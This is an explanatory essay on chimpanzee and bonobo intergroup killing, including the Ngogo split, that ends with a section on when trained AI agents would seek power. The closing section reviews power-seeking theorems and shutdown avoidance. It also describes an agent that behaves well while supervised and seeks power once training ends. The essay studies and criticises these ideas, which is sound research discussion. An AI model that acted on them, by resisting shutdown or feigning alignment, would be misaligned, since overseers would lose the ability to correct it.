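The attackers outnumbered Basie ten to one, close to the median of eight to one in killings elsewhere. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis is about parties rather than whole communities, so the attack fits it better than the sizes of the two groups would suggest. But the patrol approached a large party, not a lone male, and gained its advantage only when that party broke up. Sandel and Watts report that the other Central males at the scene fled and that others nearby did not come. If they had all stood their ground, the attack would have been dangerous for the Western chimpanzees. Either the Western chimpanzees had learned that Central parties run away, or they took a larger risk than the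 hypothesis allows.

The Western males could make up for their smaller numbers if they turned out to fight more reliably than the Central males. Suppose that a share *w* of the 10 Western males and a share *c* of the 30 Central males are present and ready to fight. To reach the ratio of 1.5 to 1 that Wilson, Britton and Franks calculated for entering a contest, 10*w* must be at least 1.5 × 30*c*, so *w* must be at least 4.5 times *c*. For example, if 90% of the Western males and 20% of the Central males turned out, nine would face six. The behaviour of the Central males during the attack on Basie makes such a large difference in turnout believable.

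Sandel and colleagues think stronger bonds among the Western males more than made up for their smaller numbers. Those bonds seem to have formed before the fighting started. This explanation agrees with evidence from Taï that chimpanzees tend to join a clash when their close partners do.

Being small could itself produce some of this cohesion. Ten males form only 45 pairs. A Western male also has less reason to leave the work to others, because he gets on average a tenth of whatever the males jointly win or defend, while a Central male gets a thirtieth. Even before the split, Ngogo's males patrolled more in years when there were fewer of them. The Western males may therefore have been reliable partly because there were so few of them, and not only because they had unusual friendships. Comparing one small, close-knit group with one large, loose one can't separate the effect of numbers from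 the effect of friendships. A better test would be to count the males within earshot at many encounters, note who approached and who left, and check whether friendships predict this after accounting for numbers.

A shortage of mates doesn't explain well why the Western group attacked. Before the split there were about 1.5 females for every male aged 12 or over. Afterwards the Western group had 2.2 and Central had 1.3. If males fought because they lacked mates, Central should have been the aggressor. Fear of a much larger neighbour is a more plausible motive, since the Western group had more to gain from reducing its rival's numbers, but there is no direct evidence for it.

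Small communities can be dangerous elsewhere too. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that the Rekambo community at Loango in Gabon killed 0.8 members of other communities a year, though it had only seven or eight adult males. Among the long-term study communities, only Ngogo had a higher rate, at 1.38 a year before its split. Most of the recent victims at Ngogo were infants, and Mitani says that a single mature chimpanzee can snatch an infant and kill it quickly. Attackers therefore need far less of an advantage to kill an infant than to kill a grown male.

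Sandel and colleagues suggest that the earlier success at Ngogo may have weakened the community, because males with less to fear from their neighbours had less reason to stay close to one another. The idea is attractive but speculative. The community held together for six years after the expansion, and in 2015 males from the future Western and Central groups still embraced before going to confront their neighbours.

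### Killing former companions

Most victims of intergroup killing are strangers to their attackers, or nearly so, but Basie had groomed regularly with Western males until 2017 and had formed coalitions with several of them. The first victim, a young male called Errol who died in 2018, never had strong ties to his killers. A photograph from 2013 shows two friends, Morton and Garrison, sitting together. They ended up on opposite sides, and Western chimpanzees killed Morton in 2024 (Dunn, 2026, *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*).

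Sandel and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees' sense of who belongs to their group depends on more than familiarity and can change. A simpler possibility is that friendships lapse when chimpanzees stop meeting, and a male then treats his former friend like any other rival. If group membership matters, Western males should attack their old friends as readily as other Central males, whereas if lapsed friendships explain the attacks, males who had been closest to the attackers, or had kept in touch longest, should be safer. Seven known victims are too few to tell which explanation is right, though Basie's death shows that years of friendship gave no reliable protection.

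Basie's death also shows how strong such ties can be. A 53-year-old male known as BF, the last to move between the two groups, helped the wounded Basie walk back towards the centre of Central's territory. BF stayed beside him overnight and was still there in the morning, when Basie was close to death.

The adaptive account more easily explains the killing of former companions than the killing of relatives. Once the males had separated, former companions competed for the same land and food. But parents from different clusters had often had offspring together, so some attackers probably had half-brothers on the other side, and killing a half-brother destroys copies of some of the attacker's own genes.

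Sandel advises against calling the conflict a civil war, although many news reports do. Wilson prefers "a group fission followed by fighting", because neither side was trying to hold the community together. Llorente thinks the label leads people to see human ideology and politics in the animals. Sandel nevertheless argues that if chimpanzees can divide and kill without language, ethnicity or ideology, such markers might be secondary in human wars too. Chimpanzees can indeed do so without cultural markers, and the same is largely true of wolves and lions. But this tells us little about how much those markers matter among humans, who have them.

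### A split without bananas

When an interviewer asked Goodall what had caused the war at Gombe, she answered, "We shan't be very sure until it happens again." It has now happened again at Ngogo, in a protected forest where nobody fed the chimpanzees. This shows that a community can split, and one side can hunt down the other, without feeding by people. Feeding may still have hastened the split at Gombe or made it worse.

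People may also have contributed indirectly to the violence at Ngogo, even though they didn't feed the chimpanzees. Mongabay describes the 2017 epidemic as human-caused, and human disease is on Ferguson's list of disturbances. If he is right that old farm clearings helped the community grow, people may have helped to make it too large. But the human impact hypothesis would still have to explain why a community weakened by crowding and disease would start patrols and gang attacks, when most primate groups that split just move apart.

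Ngogo is also unusual, which makes it hard to generalise from. Liran Samuni, who co-directs the research at Taï, told Live Science that Ngogo was among the most violent communities towards its neighbours even before the split. James Brooks, an evolutionary anthropologist at the German Primate Center, suggested in the same article that Ngogo may have grown too large to stay together once food was less abundant. He thinks the conflict is a warning about how dangerous group divisions can be, but he doesn't think biology makes such conflict inevitable. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they also form distinct groups and behave aggressively, but their groups associate peacefully and don't kill each other's members.

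## Bonobos and western chimpanzees: close relatives that kill less

Bonobos live south of the Congo River and chimpanzees live north of it, but their communities are organised in much the same way. In both species, males stay for life where they were born, females move away, and parties change through the day. Yet at the long-term study sites, observers have never seen a group of bonobos set out to kill a neighbour. There is a smaller difference among chimpanzees. Western communities, especially those at Taï, kill less often than most eastern ones.

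### When bonobo groups meet

The best records of bonobo groups meeting come from Kokolopori, a reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo where Martin Surbeck started a project in 2016. According to Zimmer (2023), Surbeck was shocked when the group he was following met another and the apes hooted excitedly, then settled down together. Over two years the team recorded 95 encounters between two groups, Ekalakala (11 adults) and Kokoalongo (20 adults). Some lasted less than an hour, others days. The groups spent a fifth of their time together, according to eNCA's *Good neighbors*.

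Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, counted how often these 31 adults groomed each other, shared food and formed alliances (joint attacks on another bonobo). Partners from different groups accounted for 10% of the grooming, 6% of the food sharing and 16% of the alliances, according to Science News Explores' *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*.

The groups spend four-fifths of their time apart, so they have few chances to cooperate, which helps explain why those shares are small. The 31 adults form 245 pairs within groups and 220 pairs across them. If every pair were equally likely to cooperate whenever both animals were around, pairs from different groups would account for about 15% of all cooperation (0.2 × 220 = 44, out of 44 + 245 = 289). Allowing for opportunity, bonobos formed alliances with outsiders about as readily as with members of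 their own group, but shared food with outsiders much less readily. This benchmark is rough because members of the same group are also often apart.

The bonobos who cooperated most within their own group were also the ones who cooperated with other groups, usually with similarly cooperative members. Only one in seven of those who gave food to an outsider got food back. They may have received grooming or support instead, but direct exchange of food can't explain much of the sharing.

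These meetings are also tense, and the bonobos' levels of the stress hormone cortisol rise, as they do in chimpanzees. Cheng, Samuni and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos*, recorded coalitions within the same two groups over 35,000 hours. Based on their counts, there were about 25 joint attacks per thousand hours when the other group was present and seven when it was absent. Of the 141 attacks during meetings, 108 targeted outsiders.

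But the attackers were mostly females, in twos and threes, and they targeted males more often than females. In 5,566 hours of meetings, all-male coalitions attacked an outsider only four times. The average male joined 4% of his group's coalitions during meetings, compared with 23% at other times. Among the Taï chimpanzees, by contrast, 86% of a community's males took part in an encounter with neighbours, according to *Group-level cooperation in chimpanzees is shaped by strong social ties*. So bonobos have plenty of conflict when groups meet, but very little of it involves males fighting together for their group.

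Bonobo groups at Kokolopori may be friendlier to each other than groups at some other sites. At Wamba, males sometimes band together against males from other groups, much as chimpanzees do. Encounters between communities are considered rare at LuiKotale, but Fruth and Hohmann (2018), in *Food Sharing across Borders*, described two communities there sharing meat, the first known case in bonobos.

### Aggressive males who fight alone

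Bonobo males are also aggressive within their own groups. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 bonobo males at Kokolopori with 14 chimpanzee males at Gombe. Observers at both sites followed one male at a time and recorded every aggressive act he committed or received, which makes the rates of aggression more comparable than in earlier studies.

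| | Bonobo males | Chimpanzee males |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts per 100 hours | 25 | 9 |
| Acts with physical contact per 100 hours | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Share of the male's own attacks aimed at females | 8% | 52% |
| Share of his own attacks made with male allies | 1% | 13% |

In both species, more physically aggressive males mated more often with females at peak sexual swelling. Among the bonobos, the two most physically aggressive males sired 80% of the offspring attributed to males in the study. Aggression therefore seems to benefit bonobo males, as long as they direct it at each other.

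Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzee males fight less often than bonobo males because their fights are more dangerous. An opponent may call in allies, and fighting within the group weakens the coalition that defends the border. This fits the Hawk-Dove game. In the earlier example, reducing the loss from an injury from 20 to 8 would raise the stable share of hawks from 20% to 50%. Bonobos who fight one on one may likewise be able to risk many more fights. The study had no data on bonobo wounds to test this, but museum skeletons show more injuries in chimpanzees than in bonobos.

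The threefold difference in rates probably doesn't hold for the two species as a whole. One of the two Gombe communities had only two males, so each had a single rival to fight. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, cite a field study that found the opposite, with chimpanzee males at Kalinzu in Uganda using more physical aggression than bonobo males at Wamba. Their own comparison of 22 zoo groups found no overall difference between the species, though groups of the same species varied a lot. The safest conclusion is that bonobos kill less but aren't less aggressive in general.

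### An infant's death and a mutilated male

*A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, March 2026) describes the first documented death of a bonobo infant after an attack by another group. On 6 August 2024, the Ekalakala and Kokoalongo groups were feeding together at Kokolopori when four Kokoalongo females and one male chased an Ekalakala mother, Rose, out of the canopy and attacked her on the ground. Fifteen minutes later, a Kokoalongo juvenile was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's adolescent brother then took the infant, swung her by the arm and dropped her about three metres. The siblings' mother, Chapman, carried the infant from that afternoon until the infant died the next day, and carried the body for two more days.

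Gareta García and colleagues regard the death as a by-product of the attack on Rose, and think the adolescent's rough handling may have been decisive. That seems right, since nobody saw an adult harm the infant, and Chapman held the infant to her chest and moved its head towards her nipples. Still, members of one group attacked a mother from another, and her infant died in their hands. Observers who had missed the day in between might reasonably have recorded the death as an intergroup killing.

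The most violent bonobo attack on record took place within a group. On 18 February 2025, five females at LuiKotale beat and bit Hugo, a 19-year-old male of their own community, for about half an hour. He lost several toes and part of an ear. He walked away but then went missing. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues, 2025) reports the case. Pashchevskaya told Live Science (*'A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet'*) that Hugo had tried to grab an attacker's infant two days earlier. She is sure he died, but Nahoko Tokuyama, a bonobo researcher at Chuo University, is less certain because males at her site have returned after months alone.

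Bonobos are therefore physically able to gang up on a victim and injure it severely. Any explanation of the species difference has to account for why their males so rarely do this to neighbours.

### Food and the supply of lone victims

Wrangham argues that bonobos kill less because they seldom find a neighbour alone. They are thought to have a steadier and more evenly spread food supply than chimpanzees, partly because they don't share their forests with gorillas. This lets them travel in large, stable parties of both sexes. On this view, bonobo males might kill if they had the same opportunities as chimpanzees.

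By the same reasoning, western chimpanzees should kill less if they stay together more, and those at Taï do stay together more. Lemoine and colleagues describe western chimpanzees as more gregarious than many eastern ones, perhaps because their communities are smaller or leopards are a greater danger. The average encounter at Taï involved three or four males and five females from the study community. Estimates of the share of encounters that turn lethal range from 0.4% to about 1%. The higher figure implies roughly five lethal encounters in some 50 years of community records, or one per community every ten years. None of the victims was fully grown.

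The small number of males at Taï is a poor explanation for the low rate of killing there. Killing was just as rare when Taï's communities were larger and lived more densely. The Rekambo community at Loango also has male numbers and a density close to those of Taï's East and South groups, but it kills 0.8 neighbours a year, about eight times the rough rate for Taï. Cohesion could account for the difference, though Lemoine and colleagues point out that cause and effect might be reversed. Females may join encounters at Taï because the encounters are fairly safe.

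They also note that chimpanzees who are used to people may have an advantage over neighbours who are not, because the neighbours are afraid of the observers and can't organise a defence. Some of the variation in killing rates between sites could therefore reflect which communities are used to researchers.

Food cannot be the whole explanation, because plenty of it also lets males gather in large parties, as at Ngogo, and these are dangerous if the neighbours still travel alone. A shortage of opportunities to kill also can't explain how a rival group treated Rose's infant before the infant died. Its members held her for a day and could have killed her at no risk, but an adult female looked after her.

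### Female allies and competition for mates

Another explanation is that bonobo females prevent male violence by forming coalitions. Scimex's *Bonobos may be forming girl gangs to get power over males* reports that, in records from six communities, females won 1,099 of 1,786 conflicts and 85% of their coalitions targeted males. At Kokolopori, females from different groups also formed coalitions, usually against a male. A male who attacked a mother from another group might therefore face females from both groups.

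Female influence can explain peaceful encounters between groups only if females have power over males and some reason to tolerate outsiders. Taking part in encounters is not enough. At least one female took part in 90% of encounters at Taï, but females there help to confront the neighbours. The explanation also accounts better for the safety of mothers and infants than for that of males, since females could easily direct their coalitions against the other group's males.

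Bonobo males may have less to fight over because females are sexually receptive for longer than chimpanzee females, so a group has more receptive females at any one time. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* suggests that males therefore gain less from taking females from neighbours. It also found that kinship between males of different groups did not explain why bonobos are more tolerant. Ovulation is also hard to detect in bonobos, so a male can seldom be sure that an infant is not his own, which makes killing infants a poor strategy.

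This predicts that western chimpanzees will be more violent when fertile females are scarce. The attacks by small parties on larger ones at Taï may be an example. But nobody has shown that Taï's lower killing rate results from having more receptive females.

### Inherited temperament

The remaining explanation is that the two species have inherited different temperaments. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, selection against male aggression changed bonobos much as breeding changed dogs. Brian Hare, who helped propose it, told Zimmer (2024) that parts of the hypothesis "clearly need refinement" after the comparison of male aggression, but added, "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." *The founder sociality hypothesis* instead traces the difference to the bonobo ancestors who crossed the Congo River.

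In captivity, bonobos cooperate better than chimpanzees in experiments where one animal can monopolise the food, though chimpanzees paired with tolerant partners do almost as well. In the zoo groups that Bryon and colleagues compared, bonobo females were more aggressive towards males than chimpanzee females were. Both species were given food, so the distribution of fruit in the forest can't explain that difference. It could be inherited, or the apes could learn it within each group. But zoo groups don't meet rival groups at a border, so they provide little evidence about killing neighbours.

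If all chimpanzees share one temperament, those at Taï should attack as readily as any others when they catch a neighbour alone, and should kill less only because they have fewer such opportunities. Researchers could test this by counting killings per opportunity instead of per year. Alternatively, western chimpanzees may have inherited a milder temperament. The 2014 comparison does not rule this out, because a model based on the number of males and the branch of the species fitted almost as well as the best one.

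### Present incentives or past ones

Bonobos are strong evidence that killing is not inevitable among apes with lasting groups, aggressive males and parties whose members change. The low rate of killing at Taï suggests that the rate also varies a good deal among chimpanzees.

The contrast is also hard to explain by disturbance alone. Researchers fed the bonobos at Wamba, and poachers probably wiped out a chimpanzee community at Taï, yet killings among the apes did not become common at either site. Disturbance may make only chimpanzees violent, but that would mean chimpanzees have a readiness to respond with gang attacks that bonobos lack, which is close to what the adaptive hypothesis claims.

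It is much harder to tell whether bonobos spare their neighbours because killing would gain them little today, or because it gained their ancestors little and they inherited a different disposition. All wild bonobos live south of the river and all wild chimpanzees live north of it, so researchers can't observe how either species behaves in the wild in the other's habitat. As long as conditions stay roughly the same, selection will tend to produce dispositions that suit those conditions, so both explanations predict the same behaviour.

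In chimpanzees, oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, rises before and during border patrols. Cheng and colleagues found no rise in bonobos when another group was present, and a fall in males. This difference could be inherited, or bonobos may simply have little to fear from their neighbours. The most useful evidence would come from bonobos whose food had been scarce and patchy for years. If they stayed tolerant, that would suggest their tolerance comes from disposition rather than present conditions. So far, groups at Kokolopori and Wamba have been found to meet more often when fruit is plentiful, but this is only a hint that present conditions matter.

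Comparing the species doesn't reveal what their common ancestor was like either. Lemoine and colleagues argue that because humans and chimpanzees both cooperate against outsiders, the simplest history is that the ancestor did too and bonobos lost the habit. The same reasoning implies that the ancestor also cooperated across groups, as humans and bonobos do, and that chimpanzees stopped. Joan Silk of Arizona State University, quoted in *Good neighbors* (2023), cautions against reconstructing human ancestors from bonobos alone, since chimpanzees are more like humans than bonobos are in hunting, tool use and bonds between males. Glowacki thinks the human past included both small-scale war and cooperation between groups.

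### What peace between groups requires

Glowacki (2022), in *The evolution of peace*, argues that peace takes more than friendly contact. In his account, only humans have lasting relationships in which unrelated groups depend on each other and both gain. He thinks cooperation between human groups goes back at least 300,000 years, but that the preconditions for peace arose only in the last 100,000 years. Explaining peace requires considering what aggression and cooperation bring to the individual, the group and its neighbours.

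These interests can conflict. Suppose trade with a neighbour is worth 50 units a year to a group of 100 people, or 0.5 each. Ten young men could steal 10 units in a raid, or 1 each, but the raid would end the trade. Each raider would be 0.5 units better off that year, while the group as a whole would lose 40. Peace would then depend on the group's ability to restrain its own members, and on the neighbours' confidence that it will. Glowacki finds it ironic that the factors that make peace possible also allow larger and more destructive wars. A group with enough authority over its young men to stop them raiding can also use that authority to make them fight.

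Bonobos at Kokolopori groom, share food and form alliances with members of other groups without any strong cultural influence. *Love thy neighbor* (2023) reports that Samuni and Surbeck think this should challenge the idea that such cooperation needs culture and social norms. If bonobos can cooperate this way, perhaps human ancestors could have lived in peace long before they had leaders or rules to enforce it.

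The objection works against anyone who thinks that tolerance between groups requires culture. It is weaker against Glowacki, because nothing suggests that Ekalakala and Kokoalongo depend on each other, and most of the food that one side gives is never returned. Bonobos may also have less need for rules that restrain raiders, because killing an outsider might gain them almost nothing. Their neighbours already let them feed in more than half of each group's range, and their males compete mainly with rivals in their own group.

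## From natural selection to training: when would an agent seek power by force?

An artificial agent, a program that chooses actions, can pick up tendencies in training rather than inheriting a temperament from ancestors, as bonobos and chimpanzees do. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and a formula chosen by its designers turns the results into a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

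### How training differs from selection

Natural selection and training both test variations and keep more of what scores well, and neither requires understanding. But they differ in ways that matter for aggression.

| | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits of different animals | Actions the agent tries |
| What counts as success | Offspring in later generations | Whatever the reward formula counts |
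| What success changes | How common a trait is | The agent's policy |
| What an injury costs | Future offspring | Whatever the formula subtracts, plus any later reward it prevents |

Serious injury probably reduces the number of offspring a chimpanzee has, but damage sets back a simulated fighter only if its designers make it do so. If they give points for captured ground, subtract nothing for damage and let damaged agents carry on as before, an agent loses nothing by attacking. According to the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, chimpanzees also attack when they are likely to suffer little harm.

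Designers can also decide who is rewarded for a gain. In the rough calculation for Ngogo, a male who helped the community gain one extra infant had only a 1-in-25 chance of being its father. In a simulated team of 25, designers can give every member the whole team's reward, so none has a reason to leave the fighting to others. This makes it harder for the algorithm to identify which agent's actions helped, because the other 24 also affected the reward. Still, training could produce agents that fight for their group more readily than selection usually would.

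Natural selection can favour a behaviour whose benefits take years to arrive. Reinforcement learning is less likely to do so because it usually discounts later rewards. If each step of delay takes 1% off a reward, one that comes 1,000 steps after an action counts for about 0.004% of its full value. Ngogo's extra infants began to arrive twelve years after the first recorded killing. A training algorithm would probably not reinforce a behaviour with such a slow benefit unless the designers also rewarded something earlier, such as winning land.

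Tendencies produced by natural selection or training can persist in settings where they no longer help. If training stops when an agent is deployed, its policy stays the same even if its surroundings change. Designers can retrain an agent much faster than selection can change a species, but they first have to notice the problem.

### Selection among finished systems

People also choose which AI systems to use, copy and build on, and this resembles natural selection more closely than training does. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Systems differ, some spread more widely than others, and the traits that help them spread become more common, even if nobody rewarded those traits in training. If a new version starts with 1% of users, and the ratio of its users to all other users grows by 50% each year, it will have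 most of the users in less than twelve years.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, argues that selection often favours selfish traits, meaning traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, a system behaves selfishly if it helps people develop smarter AIs that happen to be harder to understand. It doesn't have to be hostile, or even to have goals. Such a broad definition makes the argument easier to accept, but we can conclude little about violence from it.

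Whether this kind of selection favours aggression depends on who chooses. Most customers would drop a system that attacked them, and dog breeders have shown that people can select for tameness. The risk is greater where buyers profit from harm to others, as in warfare, or can't see the harm. A company that trains its agents to be cautious could also lose business to one that doesn't, so competition could undo the effect of that training.

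### Why many goals favour keeping options open

An agent might seek power even if nobody rewarded it for that. Power-seeking here means acting to gain or keep resources and options that would serve many different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give an intelligent agent reason to seek power, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this idea for idealised agents in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

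Suppose an agent can press a button that leads to outcome D, or go through a door and then choose between outcomes A, B and C. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going through the door is the better choice three times in four.

The theorems don't depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. D gets the highest reward in six of them, and the door is better in the other 18. More generally, suppose one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, with the outcomes relabelled, and perhaps more. Under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many of the reshuffled rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

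Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given position as the average, over many possible goals, of how well it could do from there:

Power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V − R)

Here V is the highest total reward the agent can get, R is the reward for its current position, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later. Subtracting R leaves out the reward the agent gets just for being where it is. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, and with three states it is 3/4.

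Being shut down usually leaves an agent with no further options, so most goals in such a model favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore stay alive, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's real scoring.

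Real agents seldom choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to many imperfect ways of making decisions. The agent must be "retargetable", meaning that a change to its settings, such as which outcome earns a reward, can redirect its choices. If more settings send an agent through the door than to the button, settings picked at random will probably send it through the door, but training doesn't pick settings at random.

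### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which may differ from the one its designers rewarded. Several goals can fit the same training. In the game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could learn either to get the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

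Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. If its goal makes shutting down the best choice, then shutdown, which is rewarded only once, must have a higher reward than any state the agent could revisit and be rewarded for each time. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one such state gives a new goal. Shutting down is then no longer best, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by carrying on. The agent never visited either state in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one.

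If there are n such states, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has at least n counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is three in four if n is 3, and 99 in 100 if n is 99.

The proof has six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
- That goal is a random draw from all the goals that fit the training.
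- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- The agent can't reach any state from its training once it is in the new situation.

The assumption of a random draw is the hardest to accept, because the point of training is that agents carry what they learn over to similar cases. They may do so badly, as in *CoinRun*, but they don't do so at random. If the draw were random, rewarding an agent for shutting down in a thousand training situations would do nothing to make it shut down in a new one, provided the new shutdown state counts as different from the old ones. The sign of the rewards also matters, since an agent that loses a point for every step it stays switched on could prefer to shut down.

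*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a different way training could produce power-seeking. An agent with the wrong goals might behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goals that led to it. Once the agent noticed that training was over, it could seek power more openly. This requires an agent that already has the wrong goals and can tell when people are supervising it, but it doesn't require a random draw.

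### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Critics of these arguments accept that power is useful but doubt that agents will therefore pursue it. Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what it takes to get it, the chance of failure and the alternatives. For example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

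Gallow also gave an imaginary agent random desires and worked out what it would probably do. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. But he found three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards keeping desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The bias towards later choices fits the door example, but Gallow points out that having more choices isn't the same as having more resources or surviving longer.

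In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad adds that agents pursue useful things only up to a point. He says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI agents threaten humanity, one has to show that they would pursue power even if it meant disempowering everyone else, and a proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown doesn't show this.

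*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. In its example, an agent can enter "Dreamland", a huge set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which it can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there over staying in the world, so designers could make agents safe simply by offering them Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting them is a bad way to predict what it will do.

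This objection succeeds against arguments that count states without asking what the agent cares about. In the example of the door, if A, B and C always had the same value, going through the door would be better only half the time. But the real world differs from Dreamland here, because people train agents to care about things like profits, working code or finished tasks. An agent that stays switched on can affect these in many ways, while counting sheep affects none of them. The number of states is a poor measure of an agent's options, but those options may still matter for most of the goals people train agents to pursue.

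Thorstad also objects that reshuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her didn't come close to having the opposite preference. He thinks that capable AI systems will likewise learn enough about morality to avoid disastrous goals. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said it wouldn't, for sensible moral reasons. He is right that training makes some goals far more likely than others. The model's answer is weaker evidence, because an agent can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

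### Near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim about power against Gallow and Thorstad. He proves that if one option lets an agent do everything a second option does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. If the first option also extends what the agent can do in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

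Real choices seldom have such a clear ranking, because gaining one kind of power often means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have either the power to "veto" or the power to "promote". Vetoing rules out one outcome and leaves the other three with a 1/3 chance each. Promoting raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the rest equally will prefer the veto, which guarantees it a good result, while promoting would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer to promote it, which gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Which power is greater therefore depends on the agent's goal.

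The exception is an agent that has a good chance of controlling nearly everything. In that position it would have to give up very little, so almost any goal would make the position attractive, unless the agent already expected a very good outcome or the drawbacks of trying were too great. Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts relatively little about agents with many rivals but more about an agent that could outgrow them all. Good behaviour among equals is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave without equals, just as a lone chimpanzee's silence at the border is weak evidence of what he would do with eight companions.

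### Why wanting resources doesn't mean attacking

An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so polite that they would accept whatever topping any of them suggested, so each has complete power over the topping without reducing anyone else's power.

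Many of the things agents want, including land and control over an off-switch, can't be shared like this. Even then, an agent that wants power may not want it enough to destroy its rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such agents to nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

Agents that care nothing for each other can still have a reason to avoid fighting, because fighting is wasteful. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, which they can divide. If they fight, A has a 0.8 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10. A can then expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and B can expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives A between 70 and 90 is therefore better for both than a fight.

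The range of possible deals is 20 wide, which is what the two sides would lose by fighting. A's strength affects how much it gets but not whether a deal exists. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would move to between 80 and 100 but stay just as wide. This is the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to study why states fight when both could do better by agreeing in advance on a division.

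### How bargaining fails

One common answer is private information. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A will accept no less than 70 if it is strong, but will accept 30 if it is weak. B thinks there is a one in four chance that A is strong.

If B offers 70, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B can expect only 10. The low offer is worth 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 55 to B on average, so B should make it, even though it leads to a fight one time in four. A strong A can't prevent the fight by telling B about its strength, because a weak A would say the same thing.

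Agents may also fight because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year. Whoever wins a war now takes both prizes, and each side loses 10 by fighting. B has a 0.8 chance of winning this year, but A is growing and will have the same advantage next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to B. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year and 30 next year, because A could then expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting and wouldn't accept less. B therefore attacks, even if A offers it all of this year's prize.

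Both would be better off if A could bind itself to give B all of this year's prize and 55 next year. B would get 155 in total and A would get 45, instead of the 30 it can expect from a war now. But next year A could expect 70 by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept only 45.

Chimpanzees have an extreme version of this problem, since they can't negotiate a border, let alone promise to respect it. This may help explain why they kill neighbours they could chase away instead, because a neighbour who flees can't promise not to return.

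### When attacking costs almost nothing

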